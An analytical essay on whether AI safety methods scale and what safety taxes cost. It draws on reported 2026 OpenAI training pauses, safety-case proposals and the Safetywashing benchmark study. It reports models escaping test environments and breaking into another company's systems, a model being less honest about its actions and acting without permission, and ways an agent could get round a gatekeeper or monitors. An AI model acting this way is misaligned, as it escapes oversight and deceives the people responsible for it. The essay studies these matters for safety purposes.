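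Gan also finds that companies would slow to the same pace even without a rule if they all published their capability research immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information, because their teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't copy them, whereas Gan's companies share the capability itself. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

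### What companies paid for in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and there was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the company's own threshold for extra safeguards. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

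The second pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It began after a model that was supposed to be offline during training reached another company's chatbot over the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

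OpenAI built a large collection of stored web pages for its models to use instead of the live internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that disconnecting data centres would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. He thought research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI accepted at least some of that burden, and Anthropic had started to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change. Using stored pages may also be less burdensome than the arrangement Adler had in mind.

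OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers. If so, OpenAI pays for the 20 per cent of extra computing out of its own profits, at least at first.

These decisions are good evidence that a leading company will give up weeks of training and delay a product without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so competition does not rule out all voluntary delay. OpenAI was still thinking about other developers. While announcing the August measures, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" and of preparing for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

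But the two pauses add up to only 25 days, less than 2 per cent of the 51-month delay in Gan's best rule. Both followed incidents in which OpenAI's models had got out of their restricted environments. Further break-ins could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to stop. The pauses are therefore at least as consistent with the argument that liability and customers reward safety as with the idea that companies will pay to protect everyone else. They provide little evidence about what a company would do if the danger were less visible, or if a rival were about to overtake it.

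Companies' joint commitments require less of them. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, it would therefore not slow the race, though audits could reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If every company in the model raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies would also race faster.

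None of this shows how much a safety guarantee would cost. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that does not set an upper limit on how often a model might escape. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

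OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a company had to show that the chance of escape was below a stated level before it could resume, the length of its pause would give some indication of how much time that guarantee required. The 11 days in September show only how long OpenAI took to repair its systems to its own satisfaction.

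## How to judge whether a safety proposal scales

Developers who say that a safety method scales may mean that the resources it needs grow slowly, that it still works on very capable systems, or that it improves with more computing power. A method can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, checking that a model is too weak to cause a disaster takes few resources, but the method fails completely once a model is strong enough to cause one.

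### Competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) judges each proposal by four criteria. The two safety criteria are whether the training goal is a good one and whether the trained model actually pursues it. The other two concern competitiveness. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing the whole lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do, so a proposal to build nothing would be safe but would fail this criterion.

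In one of the proposals, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. Periodically, a person with access to an earlier version inspects the new one for deception. Hubinger thinks this approach could be competitive for intellectual work but not for tasks like fine motor control. Training would stop being competitive if the models were so opaque that they rarely passed inspection. Performance would suffer if some problems required flashes of insight that people cannot reproduce by dividing the work into smaller questions.

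These criteria help predict whether a developer would use a method, but they don't separate the burden of the method from competitive pressure. A method can become impractical because it delays the next generation for longer or because rivals catch up. Only a longer delay would be evidence for the growth claim, and even then the developer would have to compare it with the total development time.

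### Arguments that stop working

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons to believe a diamond is safe from a robber. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference to a trusted adviser). They rate 16 example arguments on three scales.

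| Rating | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Needs a new kind of research breakthrough | Provides only supporting evidence | Doesn't reach the moderate level |
| Moderate | Needs further progress of a familiar kind | Can make the risk acceptable in combination with similar arguments | Works for AI that can automate half of all cognitive work, by value, in a major economy |
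| Strong | A leading company could use it within a year | Can make the risk acceptable by itself | Works for AI whose output people cannot reliably evaluate |

None of the 16 proposals gets the top rating on all three scales. Monitoring and reasoning in readable text are among the highest rated, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

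To make an inability argument, testers list ways in which a system could cause a disaster and design safer tasks that require similar skills. One suggested task is to open an account, without human help, on an online marketplace for small jobs. The testers then train the system on human demonstrations of each task, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. If it still fails, even at easier versions of the tasks, there is a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues rate this type of argument as "strong" at its maximum, because a system far too weak to cause a disaster is safe whatever it tries to do.

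"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" considers the argument that an AI system is safe because it is incapable of causing a catastrophe. The paper rates this argument's scalability as weak because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. It might, for instance, earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running. In March 2024, the paper said existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing the outcomes it was concerned with, such as escaping to an unmonitored server. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, a developer could no longer argue that the best models are incapable of such an escape.

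Scalability in this sense is the range of systems to which an argument applies, not its cost. The tax for testing inability could stay tiny until a model fails the test, and a curve like S = kC^a could fit those past costs perfectly without predicting the failure. Conversely, an argument that works for superhuman AI could rate as strong even if it made the system ten times as expensive.

### Methods that improve with computing power

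Sutton's bitter lesson implies that safety methods should improve when developers give them more computing power. Training by debate and ARC's automated search for explanations both aim to do this. Theorists can try to show that a method would be safe with unlimited computing power, while experimenters test how close real training comes to that ideal.

This is a good reason to be wary of methods that depend on how fast people can read. But a method can improve with more computing and still improve too slowly. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to n^(−b), where n is the computing used for safety, and that, as in the perfection-barrier example, each generation of AI costs ten times as much as the last and has to fail a tenth as often. The computing used for safety must then grow by a factor of 10^(1/b) per generation, so the exponent a is 1/b.

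| b | Growth in safety computing per generation | Safety tax over three generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 times | 10%, 3.2%, 1% |
| 1 | 10 times | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10%, 100%, 1,000% |

All three methods become perfectly safe with unlimited computing, but the growth claim is true only of the method in the last row. Proving that a method is safe in the limit is therefore not enough, and developers also need to measure b.

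### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety problems may shrink as models improve, without special effort. Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for these problems in *Safetywashing* (2024) by comparing dozens of language models on tests of safety and of general ability.

The main analysis used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, rescaled so that each test had the same average and spread. Each model's capability score was a weighted sum of its results. The weights came from the first principal component, the combination of tests along which the models differ most, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between them. The analysis then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. The correlation is 100 per cent if a more capable model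 always gets a better safety score, and −100 per cent if it always gets a worse one.

MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 79 per cent with capability and 80 per cent with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, the figures were 62 and 61.5 per cent. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so these two measures of alignment correlated with capability about as closely as another capability test would. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher score and present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

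adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, report that about half of the safety tests had high correlations with capability:

| Relation to capability | What the tests measured |
|---|---|
| High correlation | Human preferences, truthfulness, scalable oversight, resistance to a fixed set of attacks |
| Low correlation | Bias, resistance to changing attacks, most measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |
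| Negative correlation | Avoiding flattery, lacking knowledge that could help someone make weapons |

The negative correlations come closest to supporting the growth claim, since more capable models did worse. The weapons result is unsurprising, because a model that knows more in general tends to know more about weapons. None of the correlations measures a safety tax, because Ren and colleagues didn't compare what it takes to make different models equally safe.

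A high correlation also doesn't measure how much safety improves. If five increasingly capable models fail on 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 per cent of requests, the correlation is 100 per cent. It would also be 100 per cent if the failure rate fell from 20 per cent to one in a million. One reader suggested measuring how steeply scores rise instead, and adamk agreed that how much the scores vary matters.

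Another reader pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the effects of that training might be wrongly attributed to capability. adamk accepted that the correlations do not establish a cause, and said the method makes most sense for models trained with the same techniques. The correlations can also change, as truthfulness seemed less closely related to capability among weaker models. The models in the study included Llama 3 and others from 2024 or earlier, so researchers would have to repeat the work before applying the results to today's systems.

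A low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is good, either, because a test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

### Choosing a problem and choosing a solution

adamk and colleagues advise researchers to work on safety problems that scale doesn't fix. This may appear to conflict with the idea that safety methods should scale with computing, but the advice is about which problem to choose, while the other idea is about what a solution should look like. Resistance to changing attacks had a low correlation with capability, so it is a suitable problem. A suitable solution would be a defence that gets stronger when developers spend more computing on it. adamk and colleagues hope for something very similar, which is training that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability.

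The advice is less convincing for problems that scaling fixes too slowly. adamk and colleagues would have capability researchers handle properties that are highly correlated with capability. But safety researchers would still have plenty to do if each generation of AI failed half as often as the last and could do ten times as much damage. Safety would be perfectly correlated with capability, yet the expected damage would grow fivefold with each generation.

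### Comparing slopes

This is roughly how *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the present. Capability is growing exponentially, and more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes, and problems such as dishonesty and reward hacking remain. The essay proposes finding ways to turn more computing into better alignment, so that the alignment line becomes steeper.

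The graphs, labeled fake in the title, illustrate the writer's intuitions. Real alignment scores don't always rise from one model to the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more often went ahead without permission.

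We can only say that one line is steeper than another if both use the same unit. Suppose three successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two and four hours, and behave safely in 90, 95 and 97.5 per cent of tests. Task length doubles each time and the failure rate halves, so on a logarithmic scale the two improve at the same rate. Plotted as hours and percentages of safe behaviour, the same results make capability seem to accelerate while safety levels off.

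The same difficulty affects the *AI-45° Law*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed in 2024. Under this law, developers should keep their systems close to the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system below the diagonal increases the risk of catastrophe, while one above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily. The paper plots leading models from several companies and finds that their capability scores are much higher than their safety scores.

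Capability and safety scores come from different tests, so whether a model falls above or below the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, depends on how hard each test is. A model that scores 80 on capability and 60 on safety falls below the diagonal, but adding harder questions to the capability test could lower that score to 50 and put the same model above it. The diagonal in Cotton-Barratt's chart of safety taxes does have a clear meaning, because both axes measure resources. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) leaves empirical validation of its framework to future work.

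Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe a better unit for safety, the *nines of reliability*. A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 90 per cent reliability is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. If the other axis shows the damage a failure could do, in powers of ten, the 45-degree line has a meaning. Each tenfold increase in possible damage needs one more nine to keep the expected damage constant. But if a system that can do ten times as much damage also takes ten times as many actions, it needs two more nines, and the line has to rise at about 63 degrees. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how much damage a model could do, and ordinary tests are too small to confirm more than a few nines.

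OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide thresholds doesn't require comparing slopes. A developer would only have to show at each threshold that its safeguards, starting with monitoring, were good enough to continue. OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

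According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A threshold still needs a reliable measure of capability, and somebody has to decide how much monitoring is enough.

### Questions to ask of a proposal

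Each of these standards leaves something out, but together they suggest what a developer should be able to say about a safety proposal:

1. What does the method guarantee, and how strongly? The answer should name the requirement, the grade of guarantee and the assumptions behind it.
2. What unsafe system is the comparison? It should be the best one that does the same job.
3. Which of the four costs (finding the method, building, certifying and running) does the estimate include, and does it count lost performance?
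4. How does each cost grow over at least three scales? The strength of the guarantee should either stay the same or rise by a stated amount.
5. At what level of capability does the argument stop applying? A cost trend can't answer this, as inability arguments show.
6. Does the guarantee survive a change of architecture? If it depends on how today's models work, a new design could make it worthless.

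### A verified gatekeeper for one action

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent adjust the pumps that give patients painkillers. A small program, the gatekeeper, checks every request the agent sends to a pump. It blocks any request that would raise the patient's four-hour dose above a limit based on their weight. Engineers prove that the gatekeeper's code always enforces this limit.

The guarantee is a proof about one requirement, and it assumes that the recorded weight is correct and that the pump delivers the amount the program specifies. It doesn't rule out too low a dose, or a dose within the limit that is wrong for a particular patient. The baseline is the same agent connected directly to the pumps. The table leaves out the cost of developing a method of proof, since one already exists, and uses invented figures to show the other three costs for three generations of agent.

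| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the agent | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Building and certifying the gatekeeper | $2 million | $2.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Safety tax on development | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Running the agent, per 100,000 requests | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Staff time spent on needless refusals | $4,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Safety tax on running costs | 8% | 16% | 32% |

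The cost of building and certifying the gatekeeper hardly changes, because it does the same job however capable the agent is. But a better agent might recognise more patients who need an unusually high dose. The gatekeeper would refuse those requests, and a doctor would have to review each one. By the third generation, these reviews would cost more than the gatekeeper after about 14 million requests. The hospital could set more precise limits, but it would then have to check them medically and certify the program again.

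The proof stops protecting patients once the agent can get round the gatekeeper. The agent might persuade a nurse to override the pump, change the weight in a patient's record or break into the pump's software. Patients' safety also depends on an inability or control argument about every other route to the pump. A more capable agent could invalidate that argument even if the gatekeeper stayed the same.

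The gatekeeper may also prevent a smaller share of the possible harm as agents gain abilities. If overdoses from the pump account for half of the harm an early agent could do, a perfect gatekeeper halves the risk. If a later agent also prescribes drugs and instructs staff, those overdoses might account for only a twentieth of the harm it could do.

The proof concerns only the gatekeeper's code, so the hospital could replace the agent with an AI that has a completely different architecture and keep the guarantee. The new system would have to send its requests in the same form and have no new way around the gatekeeper.

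This proposal scales well as a way of enforcing one limit, and poorly as a way of making a hospital agent safe.

### Safety training for a general agent

Suppose a company trains an office agent to stay within its instructions and ask before doing anything risky. In 10,000 test tasks, the agent takes 10 unauthorised actions. The company says the training has cut such actions to one per thousand tasks and raised the cost of building the agent by 10 per cent.

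The guarantee is a statistical bound. If the agent fails ten of 10,000 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.17 per cent. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, that rate would still allow about 1,700 unauthorised actions a day. The bound applies only if those tasks are like the ones in the test and the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

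The company compares its agent with the same agent before safety training. But customers would not buy an agent that deleted their files without asking, so a rival that cared only about sales would pay for some of this training too. If the rival paid for half of it, the tax would be about 5 per cent instead of 10.

The 10 per cent covers the training and the extra computing needed to recover lost performance. It leaves out the research, the tests and the time people spend answering the agent's questions. If the agent asks one question every 50 tasks and each answer takes five minutes, the average delay is six seconds a task, which adds 10 per cent to a task that takes a minute.

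To show that the method scales, the company repeats the training on larger models and finds that the tax falls. But the larger models take on longer tasks and fail more often. The last two rows of the table correct for this, assuming that halving the failure rate requires doubling spending on safety training.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without safety training | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
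| Extra cost of safety training | $0.1 million | $0.8 million | $6 million |
| Safety tax as the company reports it | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Safety tax if every model must reach 1 per 1,000 | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| Safety tax if the limit falls tenfold with each model | 10% | 120% | 1,800% |

The same experiments seem to refute the growth claim if the company ignores the change in failure rate, which gives an exponent a of about 0.9. They seem to support the claim if the company holds the failure rate constant, which gives an exponent of 1.1. The exponent is above 2 if the standard becomes stricter as models become more dangerous.

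The argument could stop applying when tasks become much longer than those in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The argument would also fail if the agent learned to recognise tests, or if its work became too difficult for people or programs to judge.

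Clymer and colleagues would class this as a trustworthiness argument. They think handling rare inputs and differences between tests and real use will probably require fundamental research for advanced systems.

The statistical bound applies to one trained model, so it would no longer hold if the company changed the architecture. The company could use the same training examples on the new model, but it would have to run the tests again and might get a different result. GPT-6.1 Astra's increase in unauthorised behaviour shows that results can differ even between closely related models.

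Safety training covers far more kinds of behaviour than the gatekeeper does, but the evidence for each kind is much weaker. The company should not claim that its method scales until it has compared the costs at the same failure rate.

### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for the safety documentation it wants developers to produce during training. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. They apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to later use of the model inside or outside the company. The Indian Express describes what developers would have to do:

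- **Alignment:** Use people and AI agents to check the training data, and penalise models that try to cheat. Keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions from monitors. Track how often models recognise a test, and stop if this passes a set threshold.
- **Containment:** Have versions of the model from the same training run attack the environment that confines it, and test every service the model could reach. This includes any stored copy of the internet.
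- **Monitoring:** Watch for misbehaviour as it happens, alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. Keep records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

These practices are sensible, but a developer could follow all of them without knowing how likely a model is to escape. Anthropic suggests a higher standard, in which a safety case would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, though it thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability, with lower limits for worse outcomes. They also recommend that outside experts prepare a "risk case" giving reasons to think a system is dangerous, so that regulators hear both sides. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current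 practice.

Some safety methods could delay training much more as runs grow. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm per million actions, and each alarm pauses training for 30 minutes while somebody investigates. At 10 million actions per day of training, the pauses would add five hours to each day, making the run 21 per cent longer. At 100 million actions, they would add 50 hours, making it 208 per cent longer. To keep the delay from growing, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate as fast as the number of actions rises, without causing the monitor to miss more real problems. They could also pause only the affected part of a run.

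If developers had to write a new safety case for every frontier run, they could record how strong the guarantee was and how much money, computing and time it took. Three successive runs would then provide measurements at three scales, which almost all the evidence on safety taxes lacks. The measurements would be most useful if an outside auditor checked that the standard had stayed the same between runs.
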